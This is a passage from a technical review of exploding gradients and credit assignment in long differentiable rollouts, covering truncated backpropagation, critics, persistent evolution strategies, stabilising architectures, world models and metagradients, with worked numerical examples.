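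Rahn and colleagues moved in a straight line through parameter space between pairs of policies from the same training run. The return almost never collapsed along the line, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two policies, though it often collapsed between policies from different runs. Some of the straight paths led from a rough neighbourhood to a smooth one at a similar return, so a policy can become more robust without first becoming worse.

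One way to find such paths without knowing the destination is to test each proposed update by simulating many possible next updates and averaging the worst returns. The update is rejected if that average falls too far. Forty training steps with this filter made large drops in return rarer than forty ordinary steps did, but the filter needs many extra rollouts to judge a single update.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper method and combined PPO with a distributional critic. They penalised states where the predicted distribution of returns had heavy tails, measured by its *kurtosis*. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten seeds:

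| Robot | PPO | Rejecting updates | Distributional critic | Critic with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

Learning the distribution by itself did little to reduce the spread and widened it on Walker2D. The penalty reduced the spread by about three quarters on Hopper and Walker2D with similar returns, but increased it on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where PPO's ordinary critic tracks the effects of updates poorly. HalfCheetah's critic tracked them best, but four robots are too few to establish the pattern.

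Evolution strategies favour smooth neighbourhoods more directly, because they maximise the average return over random changes to the parameters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a trained policy's parameters can move before the policy stops solving its task. Across thirteen sets of results from simple control tasks and small grid worlds, the median distance for evolution strategies was 2.2 to 5.7 times that for PPO, depending on how the study defined failure. The comparison includes only policies that solved their task, so it leaves out tasks whose only good solutions were too narrow for either method to find.

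## What is lost when the training signal is cut short

According to premise 3, every method of avoiding exploding gradients gives up something training needs. Truncated backpropagation, the most direct method, gives up the training signal about how early actions affect late results.

### Which terms the cut removes

Truncated backpropagation usually divides the rollout into blocks of $L$ steps. Inside a block the backward pass works as before, but at the end of each block it drops the term that comes from later steps:

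$$\hat g_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } L, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t} + \hat g_{t+1} J_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The full gradient has one term for every pair of steps $k \le t$, and truncation keeps only the pairs in the same block. In a 400-step rollout cut every 10 steps, 2,200 of the 80,200 pairs remain. Losing the rest may not matter if each step's influence on later steps fades quickly, because the dropped terms are then close to zero.

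Shortening a rollout to 10 steps removes the later states and losses. Truncating the derivative keeps all 400 steps and every loss, but each loss can change the parameters only through the few steps before it. A policy can therefore still learn to act well in late states. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, note that a recurrent network usually carries its state across the cuts, so it can use old information that the state happens to contain. But the truncated gradient does not train the network to store information for use after a cut. Training an image or action generator by differentiating through only some of its sampling steps truncates the gradient in the same way.

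### A cost now and a payoff later

Suppose a robot can wind a spring at step 0 with an effort $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Winding reduces the reward by $\theta$ immediately, and the spring's release adds $2\theta$ at step 20. The total reward is $-\theta + 2\theta = \theta$, so its gradient is +1 and the robot should wind the spring fully. A derivative cut off after 10 steps includes the loss but not the later gain, so it equals −1. Starting from $\theta = 0.5$, training with this derivative reduces the effort to zero, and the robot stops winding the spring even though winding it increases the total reward.

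This example is not chaotic. The spring keeps its tension from step to step, so every Jacobian is 1 and the full gradient neither explodes nor vanishes. The truncation bias comes entirely from the delay. Averaging over more rollouts would make the estimate of −1 more precise but would not remove the bias.

If the rollout continues to step 20, the problem is visible because the recorded reward falls from 0.5 to 0 during training. But training appears to succeed if the rollout itself ends after 10 steps, since the recorded reward then rises from −0.5 to 0.

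A critic can replace the missing steps. Let $x$ be the spring's tension at step 10, which equals $\theta$, and let $V(x)$ be the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. The gradient is now $-1 + V'(x)$. If the critic is accurate, $V(x) = 2x$ and the gradient has the correct value of +1. If the critic underestimates the reward as $0.5x$, the gradient is −0.5 and training still removes the action. The gradient has the wrong sign whenever $V'(x) < 1$.

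The gradient depends on the critic's slope, which can be wrong even when the critic's predictions are accurate. If every rollout so far used $\theta = 0.5$, a critic that always predicts 1 has made no errors, but its slope is zero and the gradient is still −1. The critic can learn the spring's value only from rollouts with different amounts of winding.

### The Ant that learned to lunge

Metz and colleagues trained their Ant robot on 400-step rollouts, stopping the derivative at regular intervals, and repeated the training with different intervals. With short intervals, the Ant typically learned to lunge a short distance in the rewarded direction and stay on its feet. A narrow range of intermediate intervals produced a walking gait, while training with long intervals always failed.

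One would expect truncation bias to favor a lunge, which earns reward within a few steps, over a stride, which has to leave the body in position for the next one. The failures at long truncation lengths fit the exponential growth in gradient variance that Metz and colleagues measured on the same robot. A range of lengths between these extremes worked, so walking did not require derivatives through all 400 steps.

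### Learning rates that look good too early

Payoffs are also delayed when the rollout is itself a training run and the parameters being trained are a learned optimiser's weights, or just the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. Full training runs are too long to repeat thousands of times, so researchers usually score the result after perhaps a hundred updates. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this favours learning rates that are far too small.

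They explain the bias with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients. A small case is $\tfrac12(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$, which is steep in $x$ and almost flat in $y$. Suppose the noise in each gradient component has a variance equal to the curvature in that direction, as in their experiments, and training starts from $x = 1$ and $y = 10$. The expected loss, which starts at 1, then develops as follows:

| Updates | Learning rate 1 | Learning rate 0.1 |
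|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 300, then 50 more at rate 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The high rate keeps $x$ jumping about, which raises the loss immediately. It also moves $y$ much faster towards its minimum, but that progress shows only after the rate comes down. Choosing between the schedules by their scores at update 10, or even at update 300, therefore picks the worse one.

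Wu and colleagues prove that for plain gradient descent on such a loss, choosing the best learning rate one step at a time is optimal if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. It is also optimal without noise if the method chooses the momentum as well. The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature, which most neural networks have. On standard image datasets, tuning over a horizon of 100 steps chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, and training went much worse than with a fixed rate set by hand. They gave the tuning procedure enough time to optimise its short-horizon score well, so the poor results came from using that score.

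### Running the steps without their derivatives

Experiments on neural networks that simulate physics can separate the benefit of training on a long rollout from the benefit of backpropagating through it. List, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of training such networks in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*. One-step training starts each prediction from a recorded state. The other two methods are unrolled, meaning that they feed the network's own predictions back into it for several steps and score each one, but only one of them passes derivatives between steps. Given the same weights, the two unrolled methods produce the same predictions and differ only in the gradient.

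In the main experiments, the network corrected the output of a coarse numerical solver. Unrolling without derivatives reduced the average error by 33 per cent compared with one-step training, because the network learned to handle states that contained its own earlier mistakes. List and colleagues report a further gain of 15 per cent from the derivatives. Most of the improvement therefore came from running the steps, but the full gradient gave the most accurate networks overall.

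They then varied the number of steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, starting each run from the same one-step-trained network. Without derivatives, accuracy improved up to about 6 steps and then deteriorated quickly, while with derivatives it held until about 18. Over $m$ steps, the version without derivatives keeps $m$ terms of the gradient and drops $m(m-1)/2$, so at 6 steps it loses 15 of 21 terms.

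The limit of 18 steps is harder to explain by chaos in the equation. The equation's largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.08 per step, which magnifies a disturbance only about fourfold in 18 steps. List and colleagues point out that a network early in training can itself be chaotic, whatever system it imitates. Starting with one step and gradually lengthening the rollout worked best. Cutting the derivative chain into two or three parts did not improve on the full gradient.

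### Random cuts and adaptive cuts

Tallec and Ollivier's correction makes the position of the cuts random. At each step of the backward pass, the algorithm cuts the chain with probability $c$. If it doesn't cut, it multiplies the signal from later steps by $1/(1-c)$. The average factor is

$$c \cdot 0 + (1-c) \cdot \frac{1}{1-c} = 1,$$

so on average each step of the backward pass does exactly what it would do without truncation. Applying this from the last step to the first proves that the whole estimate is unbiased.

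In the spring example, with $c = 0.1$ and an average block of 10 steps, the payoff contributes to the gradient only if none of 20 possible cuts occurs. This happens in about 12 per cent of rollouts, and the payoff then has a weight of about 8.2. The estimated gradient is therefore −1 in most rollouts and about +15 in the rest, with an average of +1. The standard deviation is about 5.4, so averaging about 30 rollouts reduces the typical error to 1. A constant cutting probability is impractical for longer delays, since a payoff 200 steps away would need a weight of about 1.4 billion. Tallec and Ollivier therefore lower the probability of a cut as the time since the last one increases, so that the weights grow as a power of the block length instead of exponentially.

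One test of random truncation used a row of 23 units that pass half of their state to the left at each step. The loss depends only on the leftmost unit. The trainable parameter pushes the ten units nearest that end in one direction and the other thirteen in the opposite direction, so its short-term effect on the loss has the opposite sign to its long-term effect. Ordinary truncation diverged with blocks of 10 and 100 steps and converged only with 200, although a signal can cross the row in 23. Even in a block of 100 steps, the early losses get derivatives from only a few steps back. Random truncation with an average block of 16 steps converged in all five runs. On a collection of English text, where long-range effects matter less, it reduced the test error only from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character.

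Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, choose the truncation length from measurements made during training. Their algorithm periodically carries derivatives back over a long window and records how their average size changes with distance. If each further step eventually multiplies that size by at most $\beta < 1$, a geometric series bounds the sum of the dropped terms, and therefore the bias. The algorithm then picks the shortest truncation that keeps the bias below a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the true gradient. Aicher and colleagues prove that the convergence bound worsens by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$, so a bias of up to half the gradient at most doubles the bound.

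Neither method solves the problem of chaos. Random truncation restores the missing Jacobian products, including the exploding ones, and makes them larger still by multiplying them by large weights. Tallec and Ollivier can guarantee moderate values only when the system's memory decays. Aicher and colleagues' bound does not exist when derivatives grow with distance, and their algorithm then uses a fixed maximum length.

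### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid Jacobian products, but running a complete rollout for every perturbation is expensive. Applying the method to blocks of $K$ steps makes updates more frequent but brings back the truncation bias, because each block's loss then counts only towards the perturbation used in that block. Vicol and colleagues remove the bias by remembering the earlier perturbations. Their method, *persistent evolution strategies*, keeps $N$ copies of the system, each with its own state $s_i$ and a running total $\xi_i$ that starts at zero. It then repeats four operations:

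1. Draw a new random perturbation $\epsilon_i$ for each copy, in pairs of opposite sign.
2. Run each copy for $K$ more steps from its current state with parameters $\theta + \epsilon_i$, and record the loss $L_i$ of those steps.
3. Add $\epsilon_i$ to $\xi_i$.
4. Update $\theta$ with the gradient estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i L_i.$$

Ordinary truncated evolution strategies would use $\epsilon_i$ in place of $\xi_i$ and start every copy from the same state.

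The proof treats the parameters in each block as separate variables that happen to have the same value. The full gradient is the sum of the derivatives with respect to all of them. Evolution strategies estimate each derivative by multiplying that block's perturbation by the total loss, so the sum is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \Big(\sum_{\tau} \epsilon_\tau\Big) \Big(\sum_{t} L_t\Big) \Big].$$

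The loss in block $t$ cannot depend on perturbations drawn later, so its products with them average to zero. This leaves $L_t$ times $\xi_t$, the sum of all perturbations up to block $t$.

In the spring example with blocks of 10 steps, the penalty comes in the first block and the reward in the third. The first block contributes −1 to the average estimate. The third contributes +2 because $\xi$ still contains the perturbation that changed the winding. If the estimate used only the third block's perturbation, the reward would contribute nothing.

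The running total also adds noise, since it contains one more random draw after every block. Vicol and colleagues show that dividing the rollout into more blocks can lower the variance if the gradients of different blocks are all identical, but raises it if they are independent. For a small recurrent network reading a fixed sequence of 10,000 characters, the variance fell at first and then grew linearly as the number of blocks increased. Adding the exact derivative from the latest block reduced the variance by a further one to two orders of magnitude, but this requires a differentiable system.

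Vicol and colleagues trained a learned optimiser over runs of 1,000 updates, split into blocks of 4. Persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses than truncated evolution strategies and gave more consistent results. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the persistent method matched evolution strategies run on full episodes and used slightly fewer simulated steps, while the truncated method failed.

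Another test involved tuning a learning-rate schedule for a small regression problem, where the objective was rough and the schedule's effect was delayed. Optimization with exact derivatives got stuck in the fine ripples of the objective. Truncated evolution strategies smoothed out the ripples but moved towards the wrong schedule. Persistent evolution strategies avoided both problems and found a much better schedule.

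This is direct evidence against the strong form of premise 3, because the method carries no derivatives through the rollout and still assigns credit for late results to early parameters. However, the estimate is unbiased only for a smoothed objective and only while $\theta$ stays fixed. Updating $\theta$ after each block leaves the copies in states that older parameters produced, so the learning rate has to be small. The systems were also small, and the Swimmer's policy was linear.

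### Critics at the end of a short window

For robots, the more common remedy is a critic at the cut. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) introduced the *short-horizon actor-critic*, or SHAC, which runs many simulated robots in parallel for a window of $H$ steps. It differentiates through the window and maximises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H V(s_H),$$

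where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $V$ is a learned critic. The next window starts from the states in which the last one ended, so the robots also practise the later parts of the task.

*Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) studies how long the window should be. It bounds the error of the pathwise gradient by an expression that contains $B_f^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the window length in steps and $B_f$ is the largest derivative of the simulator in one step. Stiff contact makes $B_f$ very large. In a simulation of a ball thrown at a wall, the error stayed low until the ball hit the wall, then grew.

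On the Ant, SHAC earned the highest and most consistent reward with a window of 28 steps, close to the period of the robot's gait. A window of about that length includes the consequences of one stride, and the critic accounts for the strides that follow. Georgiev and colleagues' method instead adjusts the window during training according to how stiff the contacts are. Fixing the window throughout training at 29 steps, the length their method had settled on, worked better than the standard 32 but not as well as the adaptive version. The best length therefore seems to change as the policy improves.

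Georgiev and colleagues' adaptive method earned 40 per cent more reward than PPO on average across five walking and running tasks. On the Ant, it earned 41 per cent more, even after PPO had trained for three billion steps. Metz and colleagues had found the opposite, with PPO beating truncated gradients on the same kind of robot. Georgiev and colleagues used both a critic and a different simulator with softer contacts, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. But the results do show that a short derivative window doesn't have to make a robot's behaviour short-sighted.

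A poor critic can do more harm than the cut alone. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, trained a point to reach a goal in 100 steps while avoiding two obstacles, with one run for each setting:

| Steps per segment | Success with observed later rewards | Success with a learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The alternative to the critic was to add the rewards observed in later segments. Deng presents this as a way to estimate future return, but it is equivalent to plain truncation because the method treats those rewards as constants, which add nothing to the gradient. Plain truncation probably worked because the reward depended on the distance to the goal at every step, so moving closer raised the reward almost immediately. With 10-step segments, the critic's errors affected the gradient ten times per episode. The results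 for 25 steps are uncertain, since both methods reached full success in a separate test with three runs each.

### Credit through a policy's memory

A policy that cannot observe everything has to remember earlier observations, and this gives the training signal another path that a cut can block. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, separate two kinds of credit that pass through memory. *Representation credit* teaches the network what to store. *Closed-loop credit* continues from the stored observation into the physical state behind it, and from there to the actions that produced that state. If a policy stores $n = w s$ and later takes the action $a = u n$, the derivative of that action with respect to $w$ through the memory is

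$$u s + u w \frac{ds}{dw}.$$

The first term is representation credit and the second is closed-loop credit, which exists because earlier actions also depended on $w$.

Li and colleagues trained Transformer policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a moving path for 32 steps. They removed one part of the training signal at a time without changing the policy's calculations or its access to memory. When the policy could observe its velocity exactly, no cut to the signal through memory changed the final error by more than 0.3 per cent on average. When velocity was hidden or very noisy, the cuts raised the error by 13 to 34 per cent. Removing the memory itself did more harm than these cuts, and with velocity hidden, a policy that could read only the current step had about twice the error of the full policy.

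Credit through the physical states mattered much more than credit through memory. Li and colleagues weakened the state credit by multiplying the derivative from each state to the next by 0.8, which leaves about a tenth of the signal after ten steps. The final error rose to between 1.6 and 1.9 times its original value. When they removed these derivatives altogether, training stalled at 16 to 18 times the original error. With the 0.8 factor and hidden velocity, cutting closed-loop credit no longer made results worse, but representation credit remained essential. The same pattern appeared in 14 of 16 new runs.

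Blocking the derivative at every observation, including the current one, raised the error by 51 to 107 per cent, even though derivatives still passed through the physical states. This cut removes the policy's reaction from the closed-loop Jacobian, so the gradient no longer includes the effect of the policy's responses to the states it creates. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) made the same change to SHAC and found comparable performance on tasks where the policy observed the robot's state directly. SHAC's critic may have compensated for some of the missing credit, but no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

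The size of the missing gradient did not predict the damage. With slightly noisy velocity, the representation part was 1.74 times as long as the full gradient (the parts can partly cancel), yet removing it did no damage. In eight runs with strong velocity noise, doubling the number of updates changed the results: the damage from cutting closed-loop credit fell from 15 to 6 per cent, while the damage from cutting representation credit rose from 14 to 22 per cent.

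Li and colleagues could not make the comparison on a cart-pole. Its upright position is unstable without control, and when the full training signal passed back through the physical states, 23 of 64 runs ended with an error at least twice the lowest they had reached earlier in training.

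## Making the dynamics less chaotic, or averaging over them

Truncation and critics shorten the chain of Jacobians. Designers can also try to make the Jacobians smaller, because chaos is a property of the whole system that training differentiates, and they usually control part of that system. They can't change the physics of a real robot, but they can change its policy, the network architecture, the learned model of the environment, and the loss.

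### A policy that stabilises an unstable system

Suppose a state doubles at every step unless an action holds it back, and the policy pushes against the state with strength $k$:

$$s_{t+1} = 2 s_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -k s_t.$$

The closed loop is then $s_{t+1} = (2 - k)\, s_t$, and the derivative of $s_{50}$ with respect to $s_0$ is $(2-k)^{50}$.

| $k$ | Factor per step | Derivative over 50 steps |
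|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 117 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | about 0.005 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | $10^{-50}$ |

The environment is the same in every row, but any $k$ between 1 and 3 makes the loop stable. A good policy can therefore remove the instability that would otherwise make its gradient explode.

The gradient still explodes when training starts from a bad policy. If the loss is $s_{50}^2$ and $s_0 = 1$, its derivative with respect to $k$ is $-100\,(2-k)^{99}$, or about $-6 \times 10^{31}$ at $k = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update would set $k$ to about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Clipping each update to at most 0.1 solves the problem here, because eleven updates then bring $k$ to 1.1, where the loop is stable.

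Clipping works because this system is unstable but not chaotic. Its state grows without bound and never folds back, so the gradient always points towards $k = 2$, whatever its size. On a chaotic loss surface, the gradient's direction would be unreliable as well as its size.

Feedback can also suppress real chaos. The logistic map $s_{t+1} = 4 s_t(1 - s_t)$ has an unstable equilibrium at 0.75, where its slope is −2. Suppose a policy does nothing until the state comes within 0.05 of that point, and from then on adds $1.9\,(s_t - 0.75)$ at each step. The slope there becomes −0.1, so the state settles at 0.75. The uncontrolled map spends about one step in fourteen inside this range, so the chaotic motion soon brings the state close enough for a small push to hold it. Derivatives double on average at each step before the policy starts to act, and shrink about tenfold at each step afterwards.

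A strongly stable loop makes the gradient vanish. At $k = 1.9$, for example, the first state has practically no influence on the last. This is harmless if the task is to keep the state at zero. But a robot that has to wind a spring now for a benefit 20 steps later needs some part of its state to carry the effect forward undamped.

### Networks that cannot amplify disturbances

The designer of a recurrent network can rule out exploding gradients in advance. One way is to make the matrix of recurrent weights *orthogonal*, meaning it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The slope of a tanh unit never exceeds 1, so no Jacobian or product of Jacobians can stretch a disturbance. Another design uses an antisymmetric matrix, $W = M - M^{\top}$, whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so that in continuous time disturbances mainly rotate. A third builds the network from coupled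 oscillators. More generally, the designer can require the step function to be Lipschitz with constant 1, so that two trajectories never move further apart. Metz and colleagues describe a model of protein structure whose designers used a penalty to push it towards this condition.

Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that such constraints severely limit what a network can do. Orthogonal and antisymmetric designs force it to settle into fixed points or simple cycles, and the oscillator and Lipschitz designs they review cannot produce chaos either. These networks will fit data from a chaotic system poorly because their trajectories cannot diverge as the system's own trajectories do.

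A strict Lipschitz constant of 1 rules out chaos, but it also prevents small differences between states from growing into distinct choices. A robot may need that growth to settle on a side when it can pass an obstacle on either one. For example, under the rule $s_{t+1} = \tanh(2 s_t)$, starting states of 0.001 and −0.001 end up near 0.96 and −0.96. If distances could never grow, the two states would stay within 0.002 of each other.

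LSTMs are a less restrictive choice, but they can still be chaotic, so choosing them does not rule out exploding gradients. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained LSTMs that reproduced the Lorenz attractor. This result contradicts Metz and colleagues' claim that switching to architectures like LSTMs gives up the ability to model chaotic relationships.

A milder option is to start the recurrent weights close to the identity matrix, so that the Jacobians neither stretch nor shrink gradients much early in training. Metz and colleagues note that the Jacobians drift as the weights change, so the problem eventually returns.

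### Pushing the exponents towards zero

Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, corrects this drift by training on the Lyapunov exponents themselves. The method adds a loss equal to the sum of the squares of the $k$ largest exponents,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{floss}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i^2,$$

and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This pushes both positive and negative exponents towards zero, where derivatives neither explode nor vanish quickly. The calculation would be hopeless if it differentiated the long Jacobian product directly. Engelken instead computes the exponents with repeated QR decompositions, as in the earlier work on random networks, and differentiates through those decompositions.

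Engelken tested the method on networks of 80 units that had to combine inputs from different times in the past. In one task, the correct output was the exclusive-or of the inputs 35 and 70 steps earlier. Ordinary networks performed at chance once the longer delay reached 40 steps. Networks flossed for 500 rounds before training handled longer delays but failed at 70 steps. Flossing them again during training raised accuracy at 70 steps above 80 per cent. Penalising the eigenvalues of the weight matrix or the individual Jacobians did not help in the same way, which fits the earlier finding that single Jacobians do not determine the growth of their product.

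The networks in these tests started near the border between fading and chaotic activity, and their main difficulty was vanishing gradients, so the results are weaker evidence about chaos than about memory. Flossing throughout training could make performance worse, possibly because a task may need some directions to shrink or grow. The computation for each QR decomposition grows as $N k^2$, where $N$ is the number of units and $k$ is the number of exponents being adjusted, and longer delays needed more exponents close to zero.

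### Resetting the state to recorded data

*Sparse teacher forcing* allows the network to be chaotic but interrupts its rollouts. Mikhaeil and colleagues let the network run on its own predictions for $\tau$ steps, then replace its internal state with one calculated from the recorded data. This brings the trajectory back to the data and cuts the chain of derivatives. They recommend setting $\tau$ to the doubling time, $\ln 2/\lambda$, which is about 43 steps for their German temperature record, where the exponent $\lambda$ is 0.016 per step.

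An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system reproduced the shape of the attractor well with resets every 30 steps, and poorly with resets every 5 or 200 steps. The reset matters as much as dividing the data into windows. When Mikhaeil and colleagues kept the window length the same but started each window from zero or from the network's own last prediction, the results were as bad as with gradient clipping. Climate scientists use a softer version of the reset called *nudging*, which adds a term to the loss that keeps the simulated state near a reference trajectory.

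Both methods need a recording of the correct states, which is available for a weather model but not for a robot that has never walked. They also give every step its own target, so they are not end-to-end training in the strict sense.

### Predicting many steps in one call

When the environment's own derivatives are unusable, training can instead differentiate a learned *world model*, a network that predicts future states from past states and actions. The usual world model predicts one step at a time and takes each prediction as input for the next, which recreates the chain of Jacobians. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* that a transformer does not remove this chain. A transformer can connect distant steps directly, but if it also takes its own predicted states as input, derivatives still pass through every one of them, and the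 policy gradient can grow exponentially with the horizon.

They removed the predicted states from the input. Their *actions world model* receives only the starting state and the list of actions,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = g(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_t),$$

so each action affects each prediction through a single call to the network. For one layer of self-attention, Ma and colleagues prove that the policy gradient grows at most as the cube of the horizon. The result depends on the architecture. A recurrent network given the same inputs can still have exponentially growing gradients, because it builds the chain internally.

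In one test, a single action set the starting angle of a double pendulum, and the reward depended on where the pendulum was after up to 100 steps. The true gradient grew exponentially with the horizon, but the gradient through the actions model stayed stable. Following the model's gradient gave better results than following the simulator's. On eight control problems from the Myriad collection, the actions model kept working as the horizon grew, while the other world models performed poorly beyond 100 steps.

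Ma and colleagues describe the learned reward landscape for the pendulum as smooth and accurate, but it cannot be accurate at every scale because the true landscape is extremely jagged. The model probably learned an average over nearby starting angles, which resembles the smoothing that action noise provides. This helps when the broad shape of the landscape leads to good actions, but the model cannot find a solution that depends on the fine detail. The training also blocked derivatives through the policy's reading of the state. This did not reduce performance in an ablation, whereas blocking similar derivatives raised the error considerably in Li and colleagues' quadrotor experiments. Ma and colleagues' proofs assume a deterministic environment, and all their tasks had few state variables.

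*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* applies a related idea to much larger control problems. The policy proposes a block of $H$ actions, and the world model predicts the next $H$ states in one call. Training maximises the predicted rewards within the block plus a critic's estimate of later rewards. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans a new block, so it can still react to disturbances.

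On 19 simulated humanoid tasks with 61-dimensional actions, the method had the best average performance of the six compared, which included PPO and the planning method TD-MPC2. It trained in about half the time TD-MPC2 took and chose an action about 30 times faster. When the block-wise policy was kept but the world model was replaced with one that predicted a single step at a time, the best score fell from 954 to 22 for walking and from 629 to 10 for running.

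The study attributes this collapse to the repeated Jacobians, but the main experiments used blocks of only three steps, over which even a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step would amplify a disturbance by just 35 per cent. Errors in the learned model, or very large derivatives in single steps, are more likely causes than chaos in the robot. Performance was best with blocks of two or four steps and fell at five, because predicting further ahead in one call is difficult. Since the blocks are so short, the method relies on its critic for almost all long-run consequences. In a physical test, a four-legged robot stood on its hind legs for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials with this method and 4 of 10 with a standard one, but this is too few trials to establish a difference.

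### What a different loss can do

The first factor in the gradient, before any Jacobians, is the derivative of the loss. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* compares two ways of scoring a predicted normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ against an observed value $y$. With the usual log-likelihood, the derivative with respect to $\mu$ has size $|y - \mu|/\sigma^2$. With the *continuous ranked probability score*, which penalises large errors roughly in proportion to their size, the derivative always lies between −1 and 1.

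If a model makes a confident but wrong prediction, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and an error of 1, the first derivative is 10,000. Such errors are common over a chaotic rollout, so the log-likelihood combines large errors with large Jacobian products. The bounded score removes the large error terms, which was enough to keep the gradients finite at every horizon tested.

The Jacobians still multiply, as noted in the study. Reducing the gradient by a fixed factor only delays the explosion by a fixed number of steps. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, a 10,000-fold reduction delays it by about 92 steps.

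### Differentiating through a whole training run

Derivatives carried through a training run can explode too, as the experiments with learned optimisers showed. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wanted to compute the *metagradient*, their term for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to choices made before training, such as how much weight each training example receives. For standard training procedures, the metagradient was often infinite and generally useless.

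Computing the gradient through training requires the states of the run in reverse order, and storing every state takes too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm stores a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. This works only if training is exactly repeatable, which requires fixing the order of the data and all other randomness. Recursively dividing the run into $k$ segments takes memory for about $k \log_k T$ states and $1 + \log_k T$ times the computation of ordinary training. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $k = 10$, that is roughly 30 stored states and the computation of four training runs.

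REPLAY makes the exact derivative feasible to compute but not useful, so Engstrom and colleagues looked for training procedures whose results change smoothly. To test a procedure, they train the same network three times: on the original data, on data shifted by one small step in a random direction, and on data shifted by two such steps. They then check whether each weight moved in the same direction on both steps, counting the weights that moved most more heavily. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

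Engstrom and colleagues tried variations on a small image classifier. Widening the network, placing the normalisation layers before the activation functions instead of after them, and scaling down the final output all raised the smoothness score. The smoothest procedures were close to the best in accuracy, though not always the best. The score also predicted how well metagradients worked for changing the training data.

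With smooth procedures, the metagradients were useful in several applications. In a competition to select training data for an image-and-text model, the method improved on the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had improved on unselected data. Fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter language model on selected examples, rather than all the data, raised its accuracy on a reasoning test from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent. An attack that used metagradients to make small changes to the training data reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91.

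This is strong evidence against premise 3, since derivatives carried through a long rollout gave useful updates without a critic or truncation. However, in the data-selection method, the example weights act at a single chosen training step, so derivatives are carried only from that step to the end of training. The method also uses only the sign of each gradient component, which makes it insensitive to the gradient's size. Engstrom and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so it is unclear whether the standard procedures were chaotic or just very sensitive. They were also free to redesign the process they differentiated. Softening the contacts in a robot simulator is a comparable change, but as Metz and colleagues point out, a physics simulator is meant to reproduce the physics, and a less chaotic version may be biased.

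### Why a long-run average can respond smoothly

Researchers who can't change the system or its model can still change the objective. Climate scientists met this problem early because they want to know how average weather responds to a change in conditions, rather than predict the weather on a particular day. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, studied this problem in the Lorenz system, where a parameter $r$ represents the temperature difference that drives convection and a variable $z$ is related to the heat flow.

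The average of $z$ over about 26,000 simulation steps rose almost in a straight line across many values of $r$, with a slope of about 0.96, whatever the starting state. The derivative of that average, computed backwards through the simulation, reached about $10^{100}$. It was the correct derivative of the finite average, and its size grew at a rate that matched the Lyapunov exponent.

Both results are possible because changing $r$ slightly sends the trajectory along a completely different path, but the new path visits the same regions about equally often. The average depends on how much time the trajectory spends in each region, and not on the order of its visits. Plotted against $r$, the finite average is a nearly straight line covered in tiny ripples. As the simulation gets longer, the ripples become lower, in proportion to one over the square root of its length, but they also become exponentially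 steeper. The curve looks smoother and smoother while its derivative gets worse. In symbols,

$$\frac{d}{dr} \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T z\, dt \;\neq\; \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T \frac{dz}{dr}\, dt.$$

A very short simulation avoids exploding gradients but introduces truncation bias, giving the wrong answer because the system has no time to respond. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 study that differentiated a climate model over ten days and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the air near the surface by 0.12 degrees. Models that included the slow warming of the sea gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees.

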